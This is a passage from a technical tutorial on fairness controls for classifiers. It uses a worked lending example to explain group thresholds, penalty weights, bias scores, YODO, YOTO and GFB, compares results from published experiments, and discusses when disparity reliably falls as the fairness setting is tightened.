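To find the lost accuracy, take someone whose score is a distance d from 0.5. Giving them the less likely decision lowers the chance of being right from 0.5 + d to 0.5 − d, a loss of 2d. The affected people in each group have distances spread evenly from 0 to λ, so they make up λ/0.8 of the group and lose λ each on average. The product is

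accuracy loss = 1.25λ².

| Penalty weight λ | Thresholds (group 1, group 0) | Gap | Accuracy | Extra errors in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.250 | 71.25% | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.200 | 71.20% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.125 | 70.94% | 6.25 |
| 0.08 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.050 | 70.45% | 16 |
| 0.10 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0 | 70.00% | 25 |
| 0.20 | 0.70, 0.30 | −0.250 | 66.25% | 100 |

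Halving the gap loses a quarter as much accuracy as closing it, because the loss is 0.2 × (0.25 − gap)². The first decisions to change are those with scores just above or below 0.5, where the lender was almost guessing. Later changes affect people whose outcomes are easier to predict.

The exact square comes from the even spread of scores. A model that gives most people scores near 0 or 1 has few uncertain decisions to change, so even a modest reduction in the gap can add many errors. However the scores are spread, narrowing the gap by a further 0.01 at any point on the curve adds about 0.01 × λ to the error rate. For the lender at λ = 0.1, that is two more errors in 2,000 decisions.

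Beyond λ = 0.1 the gap reverses, because a negative gap lowers the total. At λ = 0.2 the gap is as wide as it was at the start, but in favour of group 0, and the lender makes 100 more errors. If the formula uses the absolute value of the gap, every λ of 0.1 or more gives the same thresholds, 0.6 and 0.4.

Menon and Williamson noticed the same problem in common disparity measures, where reversing every decision of a classifier can turn a good fairness result into a bad one. To fix this, they measure both the classifier and its reverse and count the worse result. A developer who uses the signed formula should stop adjusting λ at the value that closes the gap.

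### From a tolerance to thresholds

Few users know what penalty weight they want, but a regulator or a company policy might set the largest acceptable gap. Zeng and colleagues' FairBayes procedure converts that limit into thresholds.

1. Train an ordinary model to estimate each person's probability of the positive outcome, with group membership as one of its inputs.
2. Set λ = 0, which puts both thresholds at 0.5, and measure the gap. If its absolute value is at most δ, keep these thresholds.
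3. Otherwise, choose an interval that contains the required λ, try its midpoint and measure the gap again.
4. If the gap is still above δ, discard the lower half of the interval. If not, discard the upper half. Repeat until the interval is narrow enough.

Here group 1 starts with the higher approval rate. If group 0 does, the signs are reversed.

For a tolerance of 0.1, the lender can start with the interval from 0 to 0.5, because at λ = 0.5 the thresholds reach 1 and 0.

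| Midpoint tried | Gap | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2500 | −0.375 | 0 to 0.2500 |
| 0.1250 | −0.063 | 0 to 0.1250 |
| 0.0625 | 0.094 | 0 to 0.0625 |
| 0.0313 | 0.172 | 0.0313 to 0.0625 |
| 0.0469 | 0.133 | 0.0469 to 0.0625 |

After ten steps the interval is about 0.0005 wide and contains the exact answer, 0.06. The search has to use the signed gap, which keeps falling as λ rises, because the absolute value falls to zero and then rises again. A program that checked whether |gap| was above 0.1 would get |gap| = 0.375 at the first midpoint and discard the half that contains the answer.

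Changing the setting takes little time even for large models, because the program reuses the scores. In an experiment by Sakata and Fukuchi with 202,599 photographs of faces, finding new thresholds took 0.05 seconds. Two methods that needed retraining took 37 and 76 minutes for each new setting.

Tied scores complicate the search. Suppose the lender's model produced only the scores 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on, with 125 people from a group at each score. Moving one group's threshold past a score would change that group's approval rate by 12.5 percentage points, and no pair of thresholds would give a gap of exactly 0.10. To reach 0.10, the lender could refuse 75 of the 125 people in group 1 who score 0.55 and approve 75 of the 125 in group 0 who score 0.45, choosing them at random. Zeng and colleagues include this kind of random selection in the optimal rule whenever people score exactly at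 the threshold. A developer who wants to avoid it can use a model with finer scores or accept a gap slightly below the tolerance.

The derivation also works for equal opportunity, where only approvals of people who would repay affect the disparity. Let π₁₁ be the share of all applicants who are in group 1 and would repay, and π₀₁ the same share for group 0. The thresholds for groups 1 and 0 become π₁₁/(2π₁₁ − λ) and π₀₁/(2π₀₁ + λ). The lender's shares are 0.3 and 0.2, and both groups have a true positive rate of 0.71 when the thresholds are about 0.56 and 0.43. Accuracy is then 70.7%, and a demographic parity gap of 0.08 remains.

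### When the scores are wrong

The thresholds are optimal only if the scores are accurate probabilities. But a lender with inaccurate scores can still control the gap, because the search measures the gap from actual decisions.

Suppose the model understates the chance of repaying by 0.1 for everyone in group 0. With a common threshold of 0.5, the lender now approves people in group 0 only if their true chance is above 0.6, and the gap grows to 0.375. Searching for a gap of zero gives λ = 0.15, which sets the thresholds on true probability at 0.65 in group 1 and 0.45 in group 0. The lender then approves 43.75% of each group, so the gap is still closed. Accuracy is 69.7% instead of the 70% that correct scores would give, a difference of six errors in 2,000 decisions.

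Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, prove a similar result for their method of changing decisions. Their upper bound on the lost accuracy rises as the probability estimates get worse. Their bound on how far the disparity can exceed the tolerance depends only on the number of validation records, the labelled cases set aside for choosing the rule.

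### Deciding without group membership

Separate thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group when making a decision. Chen and colleagues instead train a second model to estimate the probability, q, that an applicant belongs to group 1, given the applicant's other features.

Their method starts with the ordinary decision at a threshold of 0.5 and asks how useful it would be to flip it. The answer is a ratio they call the bias score: the expected reduction in the gap divided by the expected loss of accuracy. For someone the lender would approve, with the signs arranged to suit the lender's gap, it is

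(q/π₁ − (1 − q)/π₀) / (2p − 1).

For someone the lender would refuse, the numerator and the denominator both change sign. The method flips every decision whose bias score is above a cutoff. It uses the validation records to choose the cutoff with the highest accuracy among those that meet the tolerance.

| Chance of repaying, p | Chance of being in group 1, q | Original decision | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
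| 0.45 | 0.2 | Refuse | 12 |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | Approve | 8 |
| 0.60 | 0.6 | Approve | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.9 | Approve | 2 |

With a cutoff of 5, only the first two decisions change. The last applicant is as likely as the second to be in group 1, but refusing someone with a 90% chance of repaying would reduce accuracy four times as much as changing the second decision.

The cutoff equals 1/λ. If the features determine the group, q is always 0 or 1 and the rule reduces to the group thresholds derived above. If the features carry no information about the group, q always equals group 1's share of the population, so every bias score is zero and the method cannot change the gap.

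This method works poorly for the lender's population. Only scores above 0.8 or below 0.2 reveal an applicant's group, so the method would produce the same rule as training without group membership, and that rule favours some people with lower scores.

The method of Chen and colleagues was usually more accurate at a given tolerance than the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues. On census income data, with 5,000 validation records, its disparity on the test data was below or close to the tolerance. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, with 1,056 of the 5,278 records for validation, the disparity missed its target by a wide margin, and accuracy was lower than with an existing method that used each defendant's actual race. Chen and colleagues attribute both results to having too few examples to estimate either reoffending or race reliably.

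A developer who estimates group membership still needs group labels for the training and validation records, although an outside party could supply the group model. A lender barred from asking applicants for their ethnicity may also have trouble justifying a model that predicts it.

### Equalized odds and random decisions

Adjusting each group's threshold may not be enough to achieve equalized odds, which requires the groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. A group's ROC curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. With one threshold per group, two groups can satisfy equalized odds only at a point where their ROC curves meet.

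The lender's ROC curves for the two groups cross at a useful point. Thresholds of 0.567 for one group and 0.433 for the other give both groups a true positive rate of 0.707 and a false positive rate of 0.293, with an accuracy of 70.7%. If a model predicts repayment better in one group than in the other at every threshold, the curves meet only at their ends, where the lender approves everybody or nobody.

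An extreme case shows why a lottery then becomes necessary. Suppose the lender could predict exactly who in group 1 would repay, while its scores for group 0 stayed the same. At a threshold of 0.5, group 0 has a true positive rate of 0.61 and a false positive rate of 0.22. To match these rates in group 1, the lender would have to refuse 39% of the people it knows will repay and lend to 22% of those it knows will default. The scores would not distinguish one certain repayer from another, so the lender would have to choose among them at random.

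Some methods only change decisions at random, without moving the thresholds. *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* (Chai, Lu and Wang, 2026) describes the method of Hardt and colleagues as one of these. If the lender started from its decisions at a threshold of 0.5 and could only flip them at random, the best way to reach equalized odds would be to refuse about 92 of the 625 approved applicants in group 1 and approve about 92 of the 625 refused applicants in group 0. Accuracy would fall to 66.7%, four percentage points below the result with moved thresholds, because a random flip is as likely to affect someone with a clear case as someone near the threshold.

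Chai and colleagues prove that combining threshold changes with random flips always gives higher accuracy than random flips alone at the same equalized odds gap. The proof assumes that the ROC curves bend downwards, as they do for a well-behaved model.

Chen and colleagues avoid most of the randomness by giving each person two bias scores, one for each requirement. The method flips a decision when a weighted sum of the two scores is above a cutoff. The user still sets one tolerance, but the program has to find two weights. The most thorough version of the search tries every line through two sampled points. For the 3,000 points sampled from the census income data, that is about 4.5 million candidate rules.

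A tighter tolerance can also reverse earlier changes. In an artificial example from Chen and colleagues, some people's decisions flipped at a tolerance of 0.15 and flipped back at 0.01. This cannot happen with demographic parity, where a stricter setting only adds more changed decisions. A lender using equalized odds might therefore have to tell an applicant that they lost a loan under the old setting and regained it under a stricter one, even though their finances had not changed.

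The results below are for predicting whether a photograph in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, is labeled "attractive". The groups are men and women, and the disparity is the larger of the two gaps in error rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 81.9% | 23.8% |
| Bias scores, tolerance 10% | 80.9% | 6.7% |
| Bias scores, tolerance 5% | 80.1% | 2.2% |
| Bias scores, tolerance 1% | 79.3% | 4.0% |
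| Hardt and colleagues' method | 71.7% | 3.8% |

Bias scores preserved far more accuracy than the older method. However, going from 5% to 1% made both accuracy and measured fairness worse on the test photographs.

Chai and colleagues propose a compromise between moving thresholds and retraining. They keep most of a neural network fixed and retrain a final layer with only four adjustable numbers: two weights shared by all groups and a separate constant for each of the two groups. Changing only the constants is equivalent to setting group thresholds, and the weights add flexibility beyond that. On census income, COMPAS and CelebA data, this gave a better or comparable trade-off than the thresholding and retraining methods they tested. Each new penalty weight requires refitting only these four numbers, but using the classifier still requires knowing each person's group.

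### A line between two networks

Han and colleagues designed You Only Debias Once (YODO) for users who want to change the setting without using group membership in decisions. YODO stores two complete sets of network weights, ω₁ and ω₂, and the mixing position α selects a point on the line between them.

Training two networks separately and averaging their weights does not work. When Han and colleagues tried it, the error rate was high in the middle of the line between the two networks' weights, even though both ends were well trained. YODO therefore trains the whole line together.

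1. It draws α at random from between 0 and 1.
2. It builds a network with the weights (1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂.
3. It calculates the loss, which is the ordinary prediction loss plus α times a disparity term (the difference between the groups' average predictions), plus a small penalty for similarity between ω₁ and ω₂.
4. It updates both sets of weights. Apart from the similarity penalty, ω₁ receives a share 1 − α of the correction and ω₂ receives a share α.

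When α is near 0, the loss is almost entirely prediction loss, and the correction goes mostly to ω₁. When α is near 1, the disparity term has its full weight, and the correction goes mostly to ω₂. The two ends therefore specialise, while the values of α drawn in between train the rest of the line. The similarity penalty keeps the two ends from becoming the same network.

YODO needs twice the memory for its weights, and training took 36% longer on average across four datasets. On ACS-E, census data for predicting employment, training took 4.25 seconds, compared with 3.53 seconds for one ordinary fair model (the paper's text swaps these figures). Training 100 separate models to get 100 settings would take about 353 seconds.

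On most datasets, YODO's single network produced a trade-off curve similar to that of 20 models trained separately at different penalty weights. Disparity fell as α rose, but the curve fluctuated more in smaller image networks than in larger ones. The best strength for the disparity penalty was 1 on tabular data and images, while comments from an online toxicity dataset needed 2 or more.

Han and colleagues also compared YODO with separate group thresholds and concluded that thresholds could not produce a smooth curve. Their test moved each threshold in steps of 0.05, which explains much of the roughness. For the lender, one such step changes a group's approval rate by 6.25 points, and the test would never try the threshold pair 0.56 and 0.44. A binary search is not limited to fixed steps. YODO still has the other advantage of using group membership only in training.

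### A network that takes the setting as an input

You Only Train Once (YOTO) is a different method with a similar name. Alexey Dosovitskiy and Josip Djolonga introduced it in 2020 for any task with competing objectives. Muhammad Faaiz Taufiq, Jean-François Ton and Yang Liu applied it to fairness in 2024 and used it to put confidence intervals around the fairness-accuracy frontier.

A YOTO network takes the penalty weight λ as an extra input. A small helper network converts λ into two lists of numbers, and the main network multiplies its internal features by one list and adds the other. Changing λ therefore changes how the main network processes a person's information without changing any stored weights.

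In the version Sakata and Fukuchi tested, the training program draws a new λ between 0.000001 and 10 at each step, gives it to the network, and minimises the prediction loss plus λ times a smooth version of the demographic parity gap. The draws are uniform on a logarithmic scale, so the network trains on values from 0.01 to 0.1 as often as on values from 1 to 10.

YOTO uses one network for every λ, so the network needs more capacity. According to Sakata and Fukuchi, the original YOTO experiments needed networks about twice as wide to match models trained for a single setting. A user who wants to meet a given tolerance must also search for the right λ, running the data through the network again for each value tried. Group thresholds avoid these repeated runs because they reuse the same scores. On CelebA, YOTO took 5.0 seconds to produce test predictions for one setting, while thresholding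 took 5.5 seconds for ten.

### Training features for later thresholding

Sakata and Fukuchi keep the binary search for thresholds but change how the scores are produced. Their method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB), trains a network to produce scores suited to a user who will later move the thresholds.

The idea rests on a theorem about how much accuracy improves when the tolerance is loosened. At a gap of zero, the lender's thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4. Loosening the tolerance to 0.1 moves them to 0.56 and 0.44, which restores the original decision for 50 people in each group. Restoring a decision raises the chance that it is correct by |2p − 1|, which averages 0.16 for these people. The lender therefore makes 16 more correct decisions in 2,000, raising accuracy from 70% to 70.8%.

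The gain would come sooner if more of the affected people had scores close to 0.6 and 0.4, the thresholds at full parity. GFB therefore adds a distance penalty during training, which applies only to scores between 0.5 and the parity threshold for the person's group. The penalty grows with the score's distance from that parity threshold, measured on the log-odds scale, where a probability of 0.5 is zero.

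One part of the network transforms a person's features, and another turns the transformed features into a score. Training adjusts the scoring part to minimise only the prediction loss, and the transforming part to minimise a weighted sum of that loss and the distance penalty. The parity thresholds depend on the scores, so the program recalculates the thresholds for every batch. It uses a smooth approximation of the number of approvals so that training has a usable gradient.

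The theorem alone does not guarantee better results at the fair end of the control's range. At full parity, people whose scores fall between the thresholds receive the decision that is less likely to be right. Moving their scores further from 0.5 makes those decisions wrong more often, so accuracy at parity could fall unless the new features also help elsewhere. Experiments are needed to determine whether the method works overall.

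Sakata and Fukuchi compared five methods on demographic parity:

- EPO (Exact Pareto Optimal search) steers training towards a chosen balance between prediction loss and disparity.
- FairBiNN assigns some layers of a network to accuracy and others to fairness, and trains them in turn.
- YOTO takes the penalty weight as an input.
- FairBayes applies group thresholds to an ordinary model's scores.
- GFB applies the same thresholds to scores from its specially trained features.

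EPO and FairBiNN need a new model trained for every setting. The experiments used CelebA, UTKFace (over 20,000 photographs labelled by age), Adult (census income records) and COMPAS. Each method had ten settings, and the results are averages over five runs.

They compared whole curves using two areas, known as hypervolumes. Each setting is plotted by its accuracy and disparity, both rescaled to run roughly from 0 to 1. The standard hypervolume is the combined area of the rectangles between each point and the worst corner of the plot, where accuracy is low and disparity high. It is large if the method has good settings. The inverted hypervolume uses rectangles between the best corner and the method's dominated points, so it is large if some settings are poor. A method with one excellent setting and several useless ones can score well on the standard measure and badly on the inverted one.

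Each cell gives the standard hypervolume, where higher is better, followed by the inverted one, where lower is better.

| Dataset | EPO | FairBiNN | YOTO | FairBayes | GFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.773 / 0.456 | 0.692 / 0.383 | 0.607 / 0.322 | 0.726 / 0.262 | 0.820 / 0.227 |
| UTKFace | 0.846 / 0.444 | 0.888 / 0.258 | 0.748 / 0.156 | 0.820 / 0.156 | 0.858 / 0.101 |
| Adult | 0.724 / 0.480 | 0.755 / 0.351 | 0.649 / 0.431 | 0.785 / 0.253 | 0.801 / 0.251 |
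| COMPAS | 0.819 / 0.221 | 0.841 / 0.216 | 0.644 / 0.366 | 0.760 / 0.172 | 0.816 / 0.140 |

GFB had the best standard result on CelebA and Adult, and FairBiNN had the best on UTKFace and COMPAS. GFB had the lowest inverted average on each of the four datasets, but the CelebA average is misleading because YOTO did better than GFB on the inverted measure in most of the five runs.

On every dataset, FairBayes, the simplest method, had a higher standard hypervolume than YOTO and a lower inverted hypervolume than EPO and FairBiNN. Part of this advantage may come from how the settings were chosen. The ten settings for FairBayes and GFB were evenly spaced tolerances between zero and the original gap. EPO's settings were evenly spaced directions between its two losses, which do not necessarily produce evenly spaced disparities. A user who tuned EPO's settings by hand could avoid some of the poor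 ones, but would need more training runs.

GFB took 1.2 to 1.7 times as long to train as FairBayes and was just as quick to adjust afterwards. It does not yet cover equalized odds, more than two groups or more than two outcomes. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that the optimal rule for several protected characteristics still corrects a threshold, but by an amount that varies from person to person.

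### How good is simple thresholding?

André Cruz and Moritz Hardt judged thresholding more favourably in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024). They evaluated thousands of models on tabular data, with equalized odds as the main measure of fairness. No other method they tested beat the fairness-accuracy frontier they got by adjusting the decisions of the best ordinary models. They argued that earlier studies had often applied thresholding to a weaker model than the other methods used, or had compared methods at different levels of disparity.

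The type of data partly explains why Sakata and Fukuchi's results differ from Cruz and Hardt's. GFB's clearest gains over simple thresholding were on photographs, where its standard hypervolume was higher by 0.094 on CelebA and 0.038 on UTKFace. The two approaches were close on tables of the kind Cruz and Hardt studied. GFB's hypervolume was only 0.016 higher on Adult. On COMPAS it was 0.057 higher on average, but the median difference over the five runs was 0.002, so a few runs produced nearly all of the average gain.

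The underlying models also differ. Cruz and Hardt could pick the most accurate model from a large pool before adjusting its decisions, whereas Sakata and Fukuchi gave every method a similar network. The proof that group thresholds are optimal assumes that the true probabilities are known, and a network of fixed size may estimate them poorly from photographs. In that case, training for fairness can produce scores that give better results when the thresholds are moved. On tabular data with a few dozen columns, a well-tuned ordinary model may already produce scores close to the best available, leaving little to gain from training for fairness.

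The two studies also use different fairness measures, so neither directly tests the other's conclusion. But GFB is itself a thresholding method, and its success on photographs is evidence that it helps to improve the scores before adjusting the thresholds. For a lender with tabular records and permission to use group membership, a well-tuned ordinary model with a binary search is the sensible first choice. A more elaborate method is justified only if it performs better on the lender's own data.

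## How reliably disparity follows the control

A user who turns a control towards fairness expects the disparity to fall, or at least not to rise. When the control is a penalty weight, a short proof shows that this holds under ideal conditions. Real systems often fail to meet those conditions, and the disparity may then stay the same, jump or grow as the setting gets stricter.

### A proof under ideal conditions

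Let E(f) be the error rate of a classifier f and G(f) its disparity, and let λ₁ < λ₂ be two penalty weights. Suppose f₁ minimizes E + λ₁G and f₂ minimizes E + λ₂G.

At λ₁, no classifier has a lower total than f₁, so

E(f₁) + λ₁G(f₁) ≤ E(f₂) + λ₁G(f₂).

At λ₂, no classifier has a lower total than f₂, so

E(f₂) + λ₂G(f₂) ≤ E(f₁) + λ₂G(f₁).

Adding the two inequalities cancels the error rates. What remains rearranges to

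(λ₂ − λ₁) × (G(f₂) − G(f₁)) ≤ 0.

The first factor is positive, so the second cannot be. The larger weight therefore cannot give the larger disparity.

The first inequality also rearranges to E(f₁) − E(f₂) ≤ λ₁ × (G(f₂) − G(f₁)). If λ₁ ≥ 0, the right-hand side is at most zero, so the stricter setting cannot have fewer errors either.

The lender's thresholds for λ = 0.02 and λ = 0.05 show both inequalities at work.

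| Thresholds | Error rate | Gap | Total at λ = 0.02 | Total at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52, 0.48 | 0.2880 | 0.200 | 0.2920 | 0.2980 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.2906 | 0.125 | 0.2931 | 0.2969 |

Each pair has the lower total at its own weight, and the pair for the larger weight has the smaller gap.

The proof holds for any type of classifier and any disparity measure. E can be a smooth training loss, and the result about errors then applies to that loss. If G is the signed gap, it can fall below zero, as the lender's does beyond λ = 0.1. The proof also allows G to stay the same over a range of weights or to drop suddenly by any amount.

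OmniFair's binary search depends on this property. Zhang and colleagues extend it to several disparities, each with its own weight, but the result is weaker. Raising one weight while the others stay fixed cannot increase that weight's disparity, but the other disparities and the error rate can rise or fall. Similarly, if a single λ multiplies the sum of two gaps, a stricter setting cannot increase the sum, but it can increase one of the gaps.

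A tolerance has the same property, apart from ties. Suppose loosening the tolerance led to a best classifier with a smaller disparity. That classifier would also have met the stricter tolerance, so it must have the same error rate as the classifier chosen there. There is no such proof for a mixing position in general.

### What the proof assumes

The proof needs exact optimisation, a penalty on the same disparity that the user measures, and measurement on the training data.

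Neural network training usually stops at an approximate solution, and two runs with the same λ can stop at different ones. Suppose each model's total is within ν of the lowest possible. Each inequality then gains ν on its right-hand side, and adding them gives

G(f₂) ≤ G(f₁) + 2ν / (λ₂ − λ₁).

With ν = 0.001, a stricter setting could increase the disparity by up to 0.02 if the two weights are 0.1 apart, and by up to 0.2 if they are 0.01 apart, so small adjustments are the least reliable. The guarantee also no longer holds if a developer retunes other training options at each setting, because the two models no longer minimise the same loss.

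Most training programs replace the gap with a surrogate. The proof then guarantees only that the surrogate will not rise, so the gap itself may still rise.

Sampling error can reverse the order of the disparities measured at two neighbouring settings on new data. Zhang and colleagues expect the order to mostly hold if the new data come from the same distribution, but they do not guarantee it. Since OmniFair measures disparity on validation data, one misleading measurement could make its search discard the half of the interval that contains the right setting.

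### When the surrogate falls and the gap does not

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) showed in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that a surrogate can be far from the gap. One surrogate they criticized was the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues, which limits the average of (A − Ā) × d, where d is a person's distance from the decision boundary. Adding the same amount to everyone's d leaves this average unchanged, because A − Ā averages zero. The constraint therefore ignores a linear model's intercept, which raises or lowers all scores together.

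The intercept affects the gap. If the lender uses S − t as the distance, the covariance is 0.05 for every common threshold t. But the gap is 0.25 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.125 at 0.9 and zero at 1.0, where the lender refuses everybody.

The covariance can also be zero when the gap is very large. Suppose 90% of group 1 are 0.1 above the boundary and 10% are 0.9 below it. In group 0, 90% are 0.1 below the boundary and 10% are 0.9 above it. The average signed distance is zero in both groups, so the covariance is zero, but the classifier approves 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0.

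This weakness can make the control ineffective in flexible models. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 records from the Adult census data, scoring each person by their similarity to people in the training set. A separate parameter, β, controlled how strongly training discouraged complicated decision boundaries. Changing the fairness tolerance had no effect on the gap when β was small, but a stricter tolerance reduced it when β was larger. They attribute this to a flexible model's ability to satisfy the constraint by greatly changing a few people's distances from the decision boundary while leaving almost all decisions the same. The gap therefore depended mainly on β, which a user would not think of as a fairness control.

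Michele Donini and colleagues found a condition that guarantees the linear surrogate is close to the gap, but they check this condition only after training, when a developer could measure the gap directly.

In 2019, Yongkai Wu, Lu Zhang and Xintao Wu used one surrogate that is never below the gap and another that is never above it, and proved that suitable limits on both keep the gap within a chosen range. On a small artificial dataset, Lohaus and colleagues found that no classifier could satisfy both limits at any tolerance up to 1.13. The gap is a difference between two approval rates and cannot exceed 1, so the method had no solution at any tolerance that would have restricted the classifier.

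### Searching on the measured gap

The remedy that Lohaus and colleagues propose, SearchFair, uses a surrogate during training but chooses λ by measuring the gap itself. It minimises

training loss + λ × surrogate for the signed gap + β × complexity penalty.

With a small λ, the model favours the same group as an ordinary model would, but a large enough λ makes it favour the other group. Lohaus and colleagues prove that the true gap changes continuously between these two values of λ.

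The theorem's most important condition is that the quantity being minimised is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards from a single lowest point. Otherwise several models could tie for the lowest value, and a tiny change in λ could make the solution jump from one to another. The surrogate must also stay within fixed bounds, and a small change in the model must cause only a small change in each prediction. Finally, people must not be concentrated exactly on the decision boundary, because their decisions would all change at once.

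Because the gap varies continuously with λ, it must be zero somewhere between a setting where it is positive and one where it is negative. SearchFair looks for that point by binary search, training a new model at each midpoint. It starts with models at λ = 0 and λ = 1, whose gaps must have opposite signs. If they do not, the developer has to try a wider range or a different surrogate. After ten midpoints, SearchFair keeps the model at whichever end of the remaining interval has the gap closer to zero.

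The search takes 12 training runs and ends with an interval about 0.001 wide. It works even if the gap both rises and falls as the control increases, because an interval whose ends have gaps of opposite sign always contains a point where the gap crosses zero. The surrogate can therefore be crude, as long as it can make the gap both positive and negative. To target a gap of 0.10, a developer can run the same search on the sign of the gap minus 0.10.

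Lohaus and colleagues tested SearchFair on six datasets, without using group membership as an input. Its gaps were always very close to zero, and only a method by Andrew Cotter and colleagues matched it. On celebrity photographs, both methods nearly closed the gap with a slight loss of accuracy, while the linear constraints made little or no difference.

Achieving demographic parity on the Adult data reduced accuracy much more. SearchFair and the other methods that achieved it produced classifiers that gave almost everyone the same prediction. A constant prediction has no gap between groups, and the continuity theorem does not require the classifier to be accurate. The ban on using group membership may be part of the reason for the lost accuracy, because the older method of Calders and Verwer, which builds a separate model for each group, almost closed the gap on census income records with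 a smaller loss of accuracy.

### When a surrogate gives the right decisions

A surrogate can measure the gap poorly and still lead to good decisions. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, worked out when minimising a smooth total gives the same decisions as minimising the true error rate plus a multiple of the true gap. Their theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that can give any score to any person. A score can be any number, and the decision is positive if the score is above zero.

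Their smooth total is a training loss minus λ times a fairness term. The conditions depend only on how steeply these two parts change at a score of zero. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ be the slopes of the loss for people who repay and people who default, and let m₁ and m₀ be the slopes of the fairness term for groups 1 and 0. For demographic parity, with both kinds of error equally costly, the conditions are:

- ℓ₁ < ℓ₀, so raising a borderline score suits repayers better than defaulters.
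- ℓ₁ − ℓ₀ = m₁ − m₀, so the two parts are on the same scale.
- (ℓ₁ + ℓ₀) / 2 = λ × (π₁m₁ + π₀m₀), where π₁ and π₀ are the groups' shares of the population. This leaves the score at zero for someone who is equally likely to repay or default and whose features do not reveal their group.

Logistic regression with a covariance penalty meets all three. The slopes of its loss are −0.5 and 0.5, as are the slopes of the fairness term for the lender's equal-sized groups. Both differences are therefore −1, and both sides of the last equation are zero.

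The second condition sets the unit of the control. If a developer doubled the fairness term, training with a weight of λ would produce the decisions that a weight of 2λ should give. The model would still be on the fairness-accuracy frontier, but not at the point the user chose.

This positive result is compatible with the failures that Lohaus and colleagues found. They tested a limit on the size of the covariance, which predicts the size of the gap poorly, and they trained flexible models on only 1,000 records. Song and colleagues use the covariance as a penalty, so its exact size does not matter. Their theorem also assumes enough data to stop a model from satisfying the penalty through a few unusual people.

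### The largest usable penalty

Even a suitable surrogate can fail if λ is too large. With logistic loss and the covariance penalty, the best score for a person corresponds to a probability of

p − λ × (q − π₁),

where p is their chance of repaying and q is the probability that they belong to group 1, given their features. If this expression is below 0 or above 1, the total keeps falling as the person's score moves towards minus or plus infinity. There is then no best model to find.

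The most extreme people in the population set the limit on λ. The lender knows each applicant's group, so q is 1 or 0, and π₁ is 0.5. The lowest repayment chance in group 1 is 0.2, and 0.2 − 0.5λ is above zero only if λ is below 0.4. The highest repayment chance in group 0, 0.8, gives the same limit. Song and colleagues scale their total differently, so their λ is twice the lender's usual one. Closing the gap takes a weight of 0.2 on their scale, which is within the limit. But if group 1 also included a few applicants with a 5% chance of repaying, the limit would fall to 0.1, and about half the gap would remain at that weight.

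In a simulation by Song and colleagues, the largest usable λ was 1.18. They restricted the features to a fixed range because the limit would otherwise have been zero. With 20,000 records, the trained model stayed close to the best achievable total below the limit and quickly got worse above it. An exponential loss has no such limit because it grows faster than the linear fairness term in both directions.

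They also trained models on the records of 150,000 borrowers to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. The disparity was the difference between the share of delinquent borrowers under 25 that the model identified and the share of older delinquent borrowers it identified. The results below are for a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible.

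| λ | Absolute disparity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 |
| 0.9 | 0.0015 |
| 2 | 0.489 |

The overall cost of errors barely changed up to λ = 1.1. Beyond that, errors and disparity both rose. The penalty kept raising young borrowers' scores after the gap had closed, and the loss used by a support vector machine can counteract that increase only up to a limit. A user who assumed that a higher setting was always fairer would have ended up with almost four times the original disparity.

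With logistic regression, the gap closed at a λ of about 0.4 instead of 0.9, so users cannot copy a setting from one type of model to another, even on the same data. The figure of 0.0015 is less precise than its four decimal places suggest, because only about 217 of the delinquent borrowers were under 25.

### Jumps from coarse scores

A classifier that follows its control perfectly in theory can still be awkward to use because the disparity changes in jumps. One cause is a model that produces few distinct scores. For example, a small decision tree gives the same score to everyone who reaches the same final branch.

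In the earlier example of tied scores, the lender's model produced only the scores 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on. Thresholds of 0.5 + λ and 0.5 − λ give these results.

| Penalty weight λ | Approved (group 1, group 0) | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 625, 375 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 500, 500 | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | 375, 625 | −0.25 |

Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.04 has no effect. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.06 closes the gap, because the thresholds pass the 125 people in group 1 who score 0.55 and the 125 in group 0 who score 0.45. The continuity theorem behind SearchFair rules out such clusters of identical scores. Finer scores make the steps smaller. If every applicant had a different score, each changed decision would move the gap by only 0.001.

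### Points that a weighted sum skips

Another cause of jumps is the weighted sum itself. Suppose a developer has three trained models.

| Model | Error rate | Gap | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 0.3 | Total at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.230 | 0.290 | 0.320 |
| Middle | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.315 | 0.330 |
| Fair | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

None of the models dominates another, so all three are on the frontier of this small set. Yet no λ selects the middle one, because it has a lower total than the accurate model only if λ is above 0.47, and a lower total than the fair model only if λ is below 0.2. As λ rises past one third, the gap of the selected model drops from 0.30 to zero.

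On a plot of error against disparity, the middle model lies above the straight line joining the other two. Wei and Niethammer note that a weighted sum cannot reach such a point. It finds only the parts of a frontier that bulge towards the corner where error and disparity are both zero. Where the frontier bends away from that corner, the control jumps from one end of that section to the other.

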